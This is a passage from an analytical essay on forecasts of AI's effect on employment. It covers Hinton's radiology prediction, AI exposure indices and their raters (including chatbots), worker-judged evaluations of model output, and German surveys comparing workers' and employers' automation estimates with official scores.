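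Radiologists may also learn to trust the tools. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham and Tan, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists over more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12 per cent by the second year. This does not prove that diagnoses became more accurate, since people can also learn to defer to a machine that is wrong.

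### More radiologists, and more scans

The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 per cent in ten years, the economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9 per cent in a year. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, 1,470 of them open for more than 60 days. The Mayo Clinic's radiology staff has grown by 55 per cent since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Hospitals are also short of the technologists who operate the scanners, though Hinton made no forecast about that job. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) puts the shortfall in the San Francisco Bay Area at about 600.

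Radiology work grew faster than the radiology workforce. Caseloads rose by 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025, partly because Americans are getting older and more of them have health insurance. Faster reading also increases demand for scans. If the time needed for each scan falls by a share *s*, the number of scans has to rise by *s*/(1 − *s*) to keep radiologists equally busy, so a 25 per cent rise in scans would cancel out a 20 per cent cut in the time per scan.

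Something like this happened when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. Radiologists at Vancouver General Hospital became 98 per cent more productive on CT scans within a year. In the United States, the number of scans per 1,000 insured patients rose by 60 per cent between 2000 and 2008. Results came back sooner, so doctors asked for more scans, and nobody laid off radiologists.

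The law adds to the demand for radiologists. Emergency doctors order scans partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, according to Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026), and radiologists take on the resulting work. More than 38 per cent of radiologists have faced a malpractice suit. Medicare and Medicaid (the public scheme for people on low incomes) pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Many malpractice insurers will not cover a diagnosis that software makes by itself, because one fault could harm thousands of patients.

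A few tools work without a doctor, but only under strict conditions. IDx-DR checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. It can be used only for adults who have not already been diagnosed with the disease, and it must reject blurred photographs. Its maker has promised to pay for certain errors.

### Which mistake mattered most

David Autor told the New York Times that forecasts of this kind often "underestimate the complexity of the work that people actually do". Rough arithmetic shows how much of the error in Hinton's forecast that could explain. If the number of American radiologists in 2016 is set at 100, the number in 2026 is about 110. Hinton's forecast, in its starkest reading, was that nobody would need radiologists.

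| What the forecaster believed in 2016 | Radiologists needed in 2026 | Miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI will read every scan, and reading is the whole job | 0 | 110 |
| AI will read every scan, and reading is 36% of the job | 64 | 46 |
| A doctor will still have to read every scan, and reading is the whole job | 100 | 10 |

All three rows assume that the number of scans stays the same. Knowing how radiologists spend their time removes more than half the error. Knowing that doctors would still be reading the scans removes nearly all of it, even for someone who shares Hinton's narrow picture of the job. The table slightly overstates how much knowledge of the job helps, because radiologists who work remotely spend much more than 36 per cent of their day reading scans.

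The second kind of knowledge is partly about AI, Hinton's own subject, where he could have asked how well a network trained at one hospital would work at another. It is also partly about radiology, since a radiologist would have known about rare diseases, surgical staples and the disappointing mammogram software. The rest is about law and insurance, which radiologists, unlike Hinton, deal with all the time.

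If Hinton mainly misjudged the job, forecasters should spend a day with a radiologist or read a study of how radiologists use their time. If he mainly misjudged the tools, they should wait for trials in ordinary hospitals before predicting dates. If he mainly misjudged demand and law, they need a health economist more than a radiologist. Gans similarly distinguishes Hinton's prediction that AI would read images, which was within his expertise, from his advice to stop training radiologists, which depended on many things outside it.

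Gans and two other economists did better in their book *Prediction Machines* (2018). They looked into what radiologists do and listed five roles that would remain for people, including choosing the image, interpreting the machine's output and overruling it. They left open whether radiologists would fill those roles. All three were Outsiders, and some research into the job was enough to make them more cautious than Hinton. Obermeyer and Emanuel had worked alongside radiologists but made much the same forecast as Hinton.

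### What radiologists expected

In late 2018 the European Society of Radiology asked its members how AI would affect their profession over the next five to ten years. About a third of respondents expected it to increase job opportunities, a little under a quarter expected it to reduce them, and the rest expected no effect. So far this looks much better than Hinton's forecast, if American employment is a fair guide to Europe. However, only 675 of about 24,000 members replied, and those most interested in AI were probably the most likely to reply. Respondents did less well on workload. Three-quarters expected AI to change the amount of reporting they did, but they were almost evenly divided over whether it would rise or fall.

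In a larger international survey of 1,041 radiologists and trainees in 2019, those with only basic knowledge of AI were more likely to fear replacement than those who knew more. They all knew the job, so their fear seems to have come from not knowing the technology.

Langlotz, a radiologist, explained his reasoning in more detail in a 2019 editorial. He expected AI to work like an autopilot, searching and measuring while radiologists handled the unusual cases, and he thought radiologists who used AI would replace those who did not. His forecast fit the following seven years well. He had consulting fees and stock options from AI companies, so he was not simply defending his profession against them.

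Langlotz was less reliable on other points. He wrote that people and machines together had always performed better than either alone, but Agarwal and colleagues later found that this did not hold for chest X-rays. He also cited bank tellers as proof that technology does not destroy jobs, but he knew banking far less well than radiology, and the number of tellers had already been falling for several years.

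It is hard to say whether radiologists as a group overrated or underrated the tools. Those in the experiment gave the AI's predictions too little weight, which looks like professional pride, but only 16 per cent thought the AI was inaccurate and only 13 per cent thought it unlikely to help in practice. They had a good opinion of it in general but still preferred their own judgement on individual X-rays.

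### Early or wrong

Hinton now says he was "way early", and recent models give that view some support. In September 2026 *Science* published a general model from Alibaba's research academy for reading medical images. Sina's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026) calls it the first general imaging AI to reach expert level, although the headline begins "Hinton was wrong!" The main weakness of older tools is that each looks for one thing, and a general model addresses this. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) reports that some systems now also draft a preliminary interpretation of a whole scan, but warns that trainees can't safely hand over a task unless they understand it well enough to notice the machine's mistakes.

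Some hospital managers want to go further. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said that they could already replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI. Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI* quotes a narrower claim by David Lubarsky, who heads a hospital network north of the city, that AI correctly reads 99.97 per cent of essentially normal scans from low-risk patients. A program that called every scan normal would get 100 per cent of those right, so the figure does not show how many abnormal scans AI would miss, which is what matters for safety.

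Hinton's forecast seems early rather than wrong about what AI could do. Within five years, AI beat most radiologists at a few narrow kinds of reading, and it is now getting closer to them in general. The forecast is hard to call early about displacement, because the number of radiologists has gone up. That trend could still reverse if AI reads nearly all scans by the mid-2030s and the payment rules change.

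The difference mattered little to a medical student in 2016. Someone who ignored Hinton and began a five-year radiology residency that year finished in 2021, Hinton's first deadline, and went on to one of the best-paid jobs in medicine. A student choosing a specialty today would finish training only a few years before Hinton's new date. When asked in the June 2026 interview whether there would eventually be fewer radiologists, Hinton said he did not know for sure.

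## Exposure indices: scores given by people who do not do the job

Hinton judged one occupation based on an idea of the work that fitted only some of the people who do it. An exposure index scores several hundred occupations at once, so the researchers who build one must either collect judgements from people who have never done most of the work or find a method that doesn't need judgements. Since the Oxford forecast of 2013, they have tried crowd workers, patents, AI experts and chatbots. As in that forecast, insiders usually describe the work through O*NET, and someone else decides which parts of it a machine could do.

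### Who gave the scores

In 2018 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell published an index of how well different kinds of work suit machine learning. It rests on 23 questions that a non-specialist could answer, such as whether it matters that people believe the result came from a human. People recruited online answered them for O*NET's work activities, general descriptions that apply to many occupations. The questions drew on knowledge of AI, but the raters' information about the jobs came from short descriptions. Epoch AI lists concierges, credit authorisers and morticians among the occupations that scored as most suitable. Somebody who had worked in a funeral home would probably have questioned the score for morticians, since much of the job is preparing bodies and looking after grieving families.

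Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans scored occupations by the abilities they need, without asking anyone about the jobs themselves. They took ten applications of AI, such as image recognition and translation, and asked whether each could be used for each of the 52 abilities in O*NET, which range from understanding speech to finger dexterity. In the first version, in 2018, they linked applications to abilities themselves, with advice from computer science students. For the 2021 version, they paid 2,000 Americans on Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, and 200 people judged each application, according to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026). Genetic counsellors and actuaries scored near the top, and dancers near the bottom.

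The economist Michael Webb scored jobs without using raters. His program extracted verb-noun pairs from AI patents and looked for the same pairs in O*NET's task descriptions, so a job scored high if its task descriptions shared wording with the patents. Clinical laboratory technicians and optometrists scored high, and mail carriers scored low. This method avoids the problem of raters not knowing the job, but the scores still miss anything the task descriptions leave out.

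In 2019, Paul Duckworth, Logan Graham and Michael Osborne surveyed 156 experts who knew far more about AI than crowd workers do. The experts rated judging the quality of logs and examining gemstones among the most automatable tasks, and teaching online courses among the least. Probably few of them had graded logs, though many had taught. The low score for teaching was fair for the technology of 2019, which was all they were rating, but it is out of date now that language models can write lessons and answer students' questions.

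In 2023 Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Rock published *GPTs are GPTs*, the index that most later work uses. Eloundou, Manning and Mishkin worked at or with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. They rated the tasks themselves, and also used ratings from GPT-4 and from annotators who had spent a long time reviewing the output of OpenAI's models.

### From task labels to a score

Eloundou and colleagues asked whether a language model could at least halve the time a worker needs for a task without lowering the quality. A rater labels the task E1 if a chatbot alone could do that, E2 if it would take extra software built around the model, and E0 if neither would. Their preferred score for an occupation, which they call *β*, counts half of the E2 tasks:

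*β* = (number of E1 tasks + 0.5 × number of E2 tasks) / number of tasks

As an example, the table lists eight tasks from the O*NET entry for medical assistants, who do clerical and simple clinical work in American doctors' offices. The label for drug refills is the published one, as reported by Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models. The other labels are illustrations of how a rater might apply the rubric.

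| Task | Label | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Authorise drug refills and give pharmacies prescription information | E1 | 1 |
| Explain treatments and doctors' instructions to patients | E1 | 1 |
| Schedule appointments by telephone | E2 | 0.5 |
| Record patients' medical history | E2 | 0.5 |
| Change dressings on wounds | E0 | 0 |
| Clean and sterilise instruments | E0 | 0 |
| Take blood samples | E0 | 0 |
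| Prepare treatment rooms | E0 | 0 |

The values add up to 3, so *β* is 3/8, or about 0.38. Counting only what a chatbot could do alone gives 0.25, and counting the E2 tasks in full gives 0.5.

A medical assistant might dispute the second label. A chatbot can write out a doctor's instructions in seconds, but the assistant explains them face to face, sometimes to a patient who is frightened or hard of hearing. If the label changes to E0, the score falls to 0.25. The average occupation scores roughly 0.3 (*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* gives 0.32 for one version), so changing this one label moves medical assistants from above average to below it. The change would matter less on the full task list, which is longer.

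The refill label may also be a poor guide to what happens in a doctor's office. An assistant probably spends less time writing to the pharmacy than checking the record and reaching the doctor. Anthropic agreed with the label in principle but had not seen anybody use Claude for the task. It suggests that laws, special software and the need for human checking hold back some tasks of this kind.

Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that their annotators knew language models well but did not come from a wide range of occupations, which could bias their judgements of unfamiliar work. They thought good labels would need people who do each job or at least know its tasks in depth. According to *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), such limitations "do not always travel with" the scores, which describe what a language model could do in early 2023.

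*Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025) reports that the human raters and GPT-4 agreed on 66 per cent of 2,087 work activities. This agreement gives some reassurance about the rubric but very little about whether the scores are accurate for the jobs, because the people and the model read the same short descriptions and could miss the same things.

### How little the indices agree

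Epoch AI compared the earlier indices occupation by occupation. Among the AI-focused ones, Felten and colleagues' 2018 version and the machine-learning index from the same year agreed best, but their correlation was only about 0.28, which means they shared 8 per cent of their variation. The other AI-focused pairs were uncorrelated. The 156 experts' scores did agree fairly closely with an older measure of how routine a job is, which had nothing to do with AI. Epoch AI could not include Eloundou and colleagues' scores because they had not yet released their data.

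An employment office choosing whom to retrain would have picked quite different people depending on which of these indices it used. This disagreement alone does not show that the raters were ignorant of the jobs, because the indices also measured different things. The patents in Webb's index describe the AI that companies were inventing before chatbots, and the 23 questions that crowd workers answered concern a general type of machine learning.

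Later indices agree much better with one another. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, had chatbots score about 19,000 tasks on features taken from Erdil's account of Moravec's paradox, such as how much people differ in skill at the task. The prompt had little in common with Eloundou and colleagues', yet the two sets of scores correlate at 0.72. Schaal's scores correlate negatively with the Oxford forecast and with both of the crowd workers' indices. Henseke and colleagues' index for Britain shows a similar split, correlating at between 0.75 and 0.80 with other generative-AI indices, at 0.21 with the machine-learning index, and at −0.58 with the Oxford scores. del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, reviewed a number of measures and found that they converge on high-wage jobs as the most exposed.

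The raters' knowledge of the jobs hardly changed between the two groups of indices, because it came from much the same written descriptions, but the technology they had in mind did change. Most of the old disagreement was therefore probably about AI, and only a small part can have been about what the jobs involve. The newer indices could still share a mistaken view of the jobs, since raters who rely on the same description will agree about an occupation even if the description is wrong.

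### Chatbots as raters

GPT-4 did well enough at scoring in 2023 that many researchers now have chatbots do all of it. A chatbot is an Outsider to every occupation, because it has been trained on a great deal of text about each one but has never done the work.

In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (2026), a working paper for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Yin, Vu and Persico gave three leading models the same tasks and Eloundou and colleagues' rubric. Average exposure differed 3.6-fold between the models, and agreement on individual labels was as low as 57 per cent. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) names the models as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 and reports averages from 0.14 to 0.51. *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, a Northwestern University article about the study, reports that one model put 3 per cent of occupations at high risk and another put 51 per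 cent. Claude rated accountants as highly exposed, and Gemini rated them much lower. The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reports that GPT-4 rated economists as 10 per cent exposed, GPT-5 as just over 50 per cent and Claude as 80 per cent.

Better technology may explain part of the rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but not the difference between models released within months of each other. Since the task descriptions were also identical, the models must have differed in how they interpreted the rubric or in how capable they rated language models. Yin and colleagues call the method circular because it uses language models to measure what language models can do.

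Other studies have found more agreement between models. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, three newer models used a different rubric, and their scores for individual tasks correlated at between 0.87 and 0.90. Henseke and colleagues had nine models rate 44 work activities in each of 25 groups of British occupations. The models ranked the combinations fairly consistently, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.92, but the share of British jobs rated more than half exposed ranged from under 0.1 per cent to 38 per cent, depending on the model. When Henseke and colleagues required AI to save half the time on an activity instead of a quarter, the share of jobs more than half exposed fell from 29 to 4 per cent, while the order of the jobs barely changed. Rankings from chatbots therefore deserve more trust than estimates of how many jobs are at risk.

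Henseke and colleagues also set out what averaging several raters can and cannot fix. In slightly simplified form, the score that rater *r* gives to task *c* is

score(*c*, *r*) = true exposure(*c*) + *b*(*c*) + *δ*(*c*, *r*) + *u*(*c*, *r*)

where *b* is an error that all the raters share, *δ* is a habit of that particular model or its family, and *u* is chance. Averaging the nine models shrinks *δ* and *u*, and raises the reliability of the ratings from 0.75 to 0.96. It does nothing about *b*, and no comparison among the models can reveal how big *b* is. Henseke and colleagues are mainly worried that the models have all absorbed the same public discussion of which jobs AI will affect. Domain blindness would end up in the same place. If none of the raters knows that medical assistants spend their time chasing doctors, they will all make the same mistake, and their agreement will look like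 accuracy.

In Schaal's study, one of the three chatbots, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated jobs with "technician" in the title as far more exposed than the other two did, whether the technicians worked in pharmacies or forests. It seems to have based its scores on the job title rather than the work.

### Scores from people who do the work

The International Labour Organization used workers' ratings to build its exposure index. For *Generative AI and Jobs* (2025), Paweł Gmyrek, Janine Berg and colleagues surveyed 1,640 employed people in Poland, who gave 52,558 ratings of how far AI could automate 2,861 tasks from the Polish classification of occupations. A small international group of experts then reviewed the results over several rounds of discussion, and an AI system that drew on those judgements scored the tasks in the international classification. In the index, about a quarter of the world's workers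 are in occupations with some exposure, and 3.3 per cent are in the most exposed category, which is mostly clerical jobs.

The workers were only loosely Insiders, because the survey recruited them by broad occupational group, and someone who keeps a company's accounts does not necessarily know what a court clerk does. Experts and a machine also worked on the scores before they were final, so we cannot tell from the index what scores the workers alone would have given.

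*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), relied on Insiders more directly. Workers judged whether a manager would accept specific pieces of work, rather than saying what AI could do. Each participant had at least six months' experience in the occupation, chose a familiar task from a list and confirmed that the example was realistic. They then rated five answers from different language models on a scale of 1 to 9, where 7 meant good enough to use without changes. Participants were not told that AI had written the answers, which should have kept professional pride from affecting the ratings.

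The study collected 60,845 ratings of 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. The workers considered 60 per cent of the answers usable without edits. They thought 49.7 per cent were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27 per cent were better. The success rate was about 6.6 percentage points lower for tasks that take a person ten times as long. These averages include models that were already old or small. Among the best models of each period, the success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from about 60 per cent in mid-2024 to over 70 per cent in the third quarter of 2025.

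The rates differed between job families, O*NET's broad groups of occupations. These are some of them:

| Job family | Usable without edits | Average time a person needs (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 |
| Construction and extraction | 68.4% | 12.1 |
| Healthcare support | 68.0% | 1.3 |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 |
| Education and libraries | 61.0% | 7.5 |
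| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 |

This is almost the reverse of the usual exposure ranking, which puts programmers near the top and construction workers near the bottom. The two are compatible because an exposure index mostly reflects how much of a job is reading and writing, whereas the MIT figures show how well AI does the written tasks a job includes. A roofer may occasionally write a quotation, and a chatbot can draft a decent one, but it can't do the roofing.

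The strictness of the lawyers has at least two possible explanations. Legal documents may be harder to get right, or lawyers may be better than people in other jobs at noticing what is wrong with a document in their own field. To separate them, the study would have needed people from outside each occupation to mark the same answers. It would be very useful to know, for instance, whether an AI researcher would have accepted the contracts that lawyers rejected. (The legal figure also comes from only 600 ratings, against 6,510 for management.)

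The MIT study still depended heavily on judgments from outside the occupations, because language models chose its contents. GPT-4 went through O*NET's 18,786 tasks and kept the 62.6 per cent that it classified as ones where a language model could save at least a tenth of the time. GPT-5 then wrote the examples and checked that each included all the necessary information and could be done in text alone. Workers could reject an unrealistic example but could not add a task that GPT-4 had left out. If AI could do none of the excluded tasks, the 60 per cent success rate would correspond to about 38 per cent of all tasks in O*NET. Even that is too high, because many of the tasks that GPT-4 kept are only partly written work, and because finding the information is part of the task in most jobs, as Coelli and Borland pointed out about the Oxford labels.

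For OpenAI's GDPval, published in autumn 2025, professionals from 44 mostly computer-based occupations wrote tasks based on real pieces of work, such as a legal brief or an engineering drawing. They had an average of 14 years' experience. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared an AI's version with a human expert's without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the first round, matched or beat the human in just under 48 per cent of the comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI reported about 71 per cent for its own GPT-5.2.

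Both exercises give evidence about technical feasibility on tasks that someone has already written down, but neither is a forecast. Insiders judged finished work, so they didn't have to imagine what AI could do, where their ignorance of the technology would have hurt them. Both studies also leave out work that is hard to describe in a written request. Because that work relies on tacit knowledge, it is the part of a job we would expect Outsiders to miss.

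### Predicting use, pay and hiring

If not knowing an occupation makes scores less accurate, Insiders' scores should predict what happens to jobs better than Outsiders' scores. *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers*, an article from the US think tank Equitable Growth, argues that there is no evidence yet to check any of the scores against. This is too pessimistic about AI use, which researchers can already observe and compare with the scores.

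Outsiders' scores predict use fairly well. Anthropic found that Eloundou and colleagues had rated 97 per cent of the tasks people brought to Claude as at least partly feasible, and 68 per cent had the top rating. Usage records are in a way insiders' judgements, because people who hand a task to a chatbot at work usually know that task. But the people who use one company's chatbot are not typical of the workforce. When Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, changed only the platform that supplied the usage data in an analysis of employment, the estimated effect changed by a factor of 1.9. Data from consumers and from businesses using the same company's AI gave effects in opposite directions.

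Henseke and colleagues' index combines Insider and Outsider judgement. Chatbots rated how much AI could help with each activity, but thousands of British workers said how important each activity was in their own jobs. The researchers then checked the index against the same workers' reports of using AI software in 2023 and 2024. When a worker who used AI was compared with one who did not, the user had the higher exposure score 72 per cent of the time. Workers at the 75th percentile of exposure were about 23 percentage points more likely to use AI than those at the 25th.

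The researchers then added other indices to the calculation to see how much of the 23 points they could account for. Five indices from before the chatbots accounted for almost none of it. Three that drew on human ratings reduced the 23 points to 16, and adding GPT-4's version of the Eloundou scores reduced it only to 15, so GPT-4's scores added little to the human ratings for this purpose. Some of the remaining 15 points may come from the workers' descriptions of their own jobs, but other differences in method could also explain them. Workers who have heard that their job is exposed may also be more likely to call their software AI, which would make all the indices look more accurate than they are.

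The 44 activities in the British survey cover only about a third of working hours. When Henseke and colleagues assumed that AI could help with none of the remaining time, the index predicted AI use less well, and when they assumed it could help with all of it, the index did little better than chance. So the unlisted part of the job probably also includes both work that AI can help with and work that it can't, which is mildly reassuring about indices built on lists of tasks.

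Pay and hiring are much harder to interpret. In Britain, pay in the more exposed occupations has fallen by about 2 per cent relative to the less exposed ones since 2022, whichever of the nine chatbots' scores are used. But the pay gap between them had been narrowing since before ChatGPT appeared. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) makes the same point about timing in its title. Job adverts also fell more in exposed occupations, until the researchers allowed for how easily people could do the work from home. After that adjustment, adverts rose with exposure on seven of the nine chatbots' scores, and the average effect was indistinguishable from zero. People can do most exposed jobs from home, so the effects of exposure and home working are very hard to separate.

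American results also depend on the rater. When Yin and colleagues linked exposure to employment in US counties, one model's scores implied significant losses and another's implied a small, uncertain gain. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, combined an exposure measure from OpenAI with data on which jobs had adopted AI. Workers who were high on both had larger falls than others in their chances of finding a job or switching jobs. Exposure scores leave out adoption, so combining the two looks more promising than refining the scores alone.

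An older result is some evidence against the idea that raters need to know the job. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues studied job adverts from the 2010s and found that companies whose work was exposed to AI hired more AI specialists and fewer people for other roles. The pattern held when exposure was measured with Webb's index or Felten and colleagues' index, but it was less robust with the machine-learning index, whose raters had judged the work directly. Webb matched words in patents, and Felten and colleagues linked AI applications to abilities, so neither index relied on anyone judging a job.

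None of these studies compares an index scored by workers with one scored by outsiders. Most of the data for a first comparison already exist. Researchers could take the tasks in the MIT study, have people who know AI but not the occupations mark the same answers, and see whose marks better predict which tasks workers hand over to AI in the following year. They would have to do this soon, because the newest model in the MIT ratings came out in August 2025.

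## Workers and employers judging their own jobs

Germany's Federal Employment Agency runs a website, the Job-Futuromat, that gives an automation score for each of about 4,000 occupations. Two groups of economists have used it to compare outsiders' scores with insiders' estimates for the same jobs. They asked people how much of the work machines could do, showed some of them the website's score, and recorded what changed.

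The agency's research institute starts from a list of each occupation's core tasks. Experts decide whether a computer or a computer-controlled machine could already do each task entirely, and the score is

automatability = 100 × (core tasks a machine could do) / (all core tasks)

Like most exposure indices, it rests on Outsiders' judgement of a written task list.

### The tax advisers

Between November 2024 and April 2025, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) emailed a survey for *Beliefs about Bots* to the whole official register of German tax advisers, more than 80,000 addresses. After removing people who no longer practised and some implausible answers, they had 1,736 responses, about 2 per cent of the addresses. Three-quarters of the respondents were self-employed, and the median firm had nine employees.

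Each adviser estimated the percentage of core activities that machines could do, as of 2024, in four occupations: tax clerk, certified tax assistant (a better-qualified clerk), tax adviser and auditor. The researchers then randomly divided the advisers into four groups. Three groups saw an animated chart of their own estimates beside the official scores. One of these groups saw the scores for clerks and assistants, one saw those for advisers and auditors, and one saw all four. The control group saw only their own estimates. All the advisers then estimated again and answered questions about their firm's plans.

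| Occupation | Official score | Advisers whose first estimate was lower | Average rise among those shown all four scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax clerk | 100% | 99.3% | 13.1 points |
| Certified tax assistant | 80% | 93.9% | 12.2 points |
| Tax adviser | 62% | 97.7% | 9.1 points |
| Auditor | 57% | 89.1% | 9.3 points |

The advisers put the occupations in much the same order as the official scores but thought all of them harder to automate. Brüll and colleagues describe the revisions with a simple model of learning:

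new estimate = (1 − *a*) × old estimate + *a* × official score

Here *a* is the weight that a person gives to the official score. If people learn this way, those who start furthest from the score should move furthest. Estimates for clerks and assistants followed this pattern, but advisers' estimates for their own occupation did not, and the estimated *a* was indistinguishable from zero. Advisers who started far below 62 per cent moved about as much as those who started close to it. People who saw only the scores for advisers and auditors also raised their estimates for clerks, so some of the change looks like a general increase, with little reconsideration of particular tasks.

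Seeing the scores did not measurably change advisers' staffing plans. Those in the control group expected to dismiss the equivalent of 23 per cent of their workforce over three years and to hire 14 per cent. Brüll and colleagues also matched the respondents to job adverts from April to August 2025. About 1.3 per cent of firms would normally have posted one, and the estimated effect of the scores was a rise of 0.15 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −0.19 to +0.50). They say this excludes even moderate effects, which seems slightly too strong, since a fall of 0.19 points would be about a seventh of the normal rate.

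The scores did raise advisers' expected profit growth, by 2.6 percentage points, but raised expected wage growth by only 0.3. The share planning to adopt AI rose by 9.4 points from 71 per cent. The law fixes many of the fees that German tax advisers charge, so a firm whose clerks work faster earns more by serving more clients. There were also more than 3.5 vacancies for every unemployed tax clerk in 2023. An adviser could therefore believe that software can do most of a clerk's tasks and still want to hire a clerk, without contradiction.

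### Why the gap does not show that the advisers were wrong

Brüll and colleagues say that employers "systematically underestimate" automation, but the official score they used as the benchmark is also an opinion, since nobody has seen a machine do all the work of a tax clerk. When the score is 100 per cent, nobody can overestimate it, so an adviser who said 95 per cent counts as underestimating, and so does one who said 20.

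The advisers may have known about work that the list omits. When Brüll and colleagues asked why firms hire clerks whose tasks machines could do, many answered that tax advice is a "people's business" in which clients want explanations, confidentiality and somebody to talk to. Some clients hand over a year's receipts in a shoebox for sorting, which the task label "bookkeeping" does not convey. Other reasons that firms need staff, such as the rule that only licensed advisers may prepare certain filings, affect adoption but not technical feasibility. Advisers who had those reasons in mind were answering a different question from the experts.

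Independent evidence supports both sides. The official scores have some predictive value, since occupations with higher scores have tended to grow more slowly. Brüll and colleagues defend the 100 per cent score for clerks because ordinary accounting software already had an equivalent for virtually every listed task before generative AI. But office and administrative workers in the MIT study by Mertens and colleagues accepted only 63.9 per cent of the AI's written work unedited. Accounting software may do better on accounts than language models did on those tasks, but the figure suggests that an adviser could doubt the 100 per cent score without being defensive.

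Ignorance of AI could also explain low estimates. More than two-thirds of the firms with up to three employees never used generative AI, and neither did 39 per cent of the larger firms. Most respondents run their own firms and would profit from automating a clerk's work, so they have less financial reason to underrate what machines can do with it. Professional pride is harder to rule out, because advisers' estimates were more likely to fall below the official score for their own occupation than for auditing, although the two scores are only five points apart. Advisers may have been protecting their own trade, or they may equally have known what the list leaves out of tax advice and failed to notice what it leaves out of auditing, which would be domain blindness.

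### Employees across the German economy

The tax advisers were employers from one profession. For *Automatability of Occupations, Workers' Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train* (2023), Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner had already surveyed 3,012 employed Germans in 1,118 occupations in May and June 2022. Each person estimated the share of their occupation's core activities that machines could do. Of these estimates, 67.5 per cent were more than five points below the official score, 21.4 per cent were more than five points above it and 11.1 per cent were within five points of it.

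The workers' estimates correlated only weakly with the scores (0.2). In occupations scored below 50 per cent, the median estimate was 20 and the median score 25. In the rest, the median estimate was 30 and the median score 75. Lergetporer and colleagues conclude that people in the most automatable jobs misjudge their jobs' automatability most. But if nearly everybody gives an estimate between 20 and 30, the largest gaps will be where the scores are highest, whether the workers or the scores are wrong.

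The scores give every core task equal weight, and Lergetporer and colleagues acknowledge that this can mislead about a particular job. If a machine could do three of an occupation's five core tasks, the occupation's score is 60 per cent. A worker who spends one hour of an eight-hour day on those three tasks, and judges by hours, would say about 13 per cent.

The researchers then showed about half of the workers, chosen at random, the official score for their occupation and asked everyone about their own particular job. Workers who had not seen the score put their own job at 26.8 per cent on average, when the average score for their occupations was 52.1 per cent. Seeing the score raised the estimate by 5.1 points and narrowed the gap from 25.3 points to 18.3. An individual may well have a job that is harder to automate than the occupation as a whole, but most workers cannot, because in a large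 sample the jobs that are harder to automate than their occupation should roughly balance those that are easier. So either the workers' estimates were still too low after they saw the scores, or the scores were too high.

The survey took place a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and the scores reflected the technology of 2019. Machines can now do much more office work, so an administrative worker's answer of 27 per cent would be harder to defend today.

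### Other people's jobs

In many polls, people expect automation to harm others more than themselves. In 2017 the news site Quartz surveyed 1,600 self-selected readers, most of them American (Route Fifty, 2017). *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*, by the US think tank EIG, draws on a poll of more than 1,500 American workers. The polling company YouGov and the training company Udemy questioned more than 4,500 adults in four countries, and Digital Watch's *Most workers see AI risk but not for themselves* gives the British results. Lergetporer and colleagues cite a German poll about losing out from structural change, including digital technology.

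| Who answered | Concern about jobs or the economy | Concern about themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Quartz readers, 2017 | 90% thought up to half of jobs would go within five years | 9% at most saw a risk to their own job |
| Germans, 2022 | 53.8% saw more losers than winners | 26.6% saw themselves as losers |
| American workers (EIG) | 42% saw AI as a threat to jobs broadly | 24% saw it as a threat to their own career |
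| British adults (YouGov and Udemy) | 70% worried about the economy | 39% worried about the effect on themselves |

According to Claims Journal (2017), three-quarters of Americans in a Pew survey found it at least somewhat realistic that machines would eventually do most jobs, but few expected machines to do their own. In Ipsos' *What workers are saying about AI*, a clear majority of American workers expect AI to affect their work, while 6 per cent expect it to replace their job. The people most exposed to AI do not seem especially worried either. In a survey by Pew Research Center (2023), 26 per cent of workers in professional, scientific and technical services thought AI would help them more than hurt them, compared with 14 per cent in hospitality, services and arts.

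These answers do not have to contradict each other. If AI were going to replace one worker in ten and everybody knew which ones, 90 per cent would truthfully call their own job safe while all of them agreed that AI destroys jobs. To find an inconsistency, a pollster would have to ask for numbers. Let *p* be the chance that a person gives of losing their own job to machines, and *q* the share of all jobs that the same person expects to go. In a representative sample,

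average *p* = average *q*

if the group's views are consistent, because the chances for individual jobs must add up to the total. None of these polls asked for both figures. The Quartz readers come closest to a contradiction, although "up to half" could also mean hardly any.

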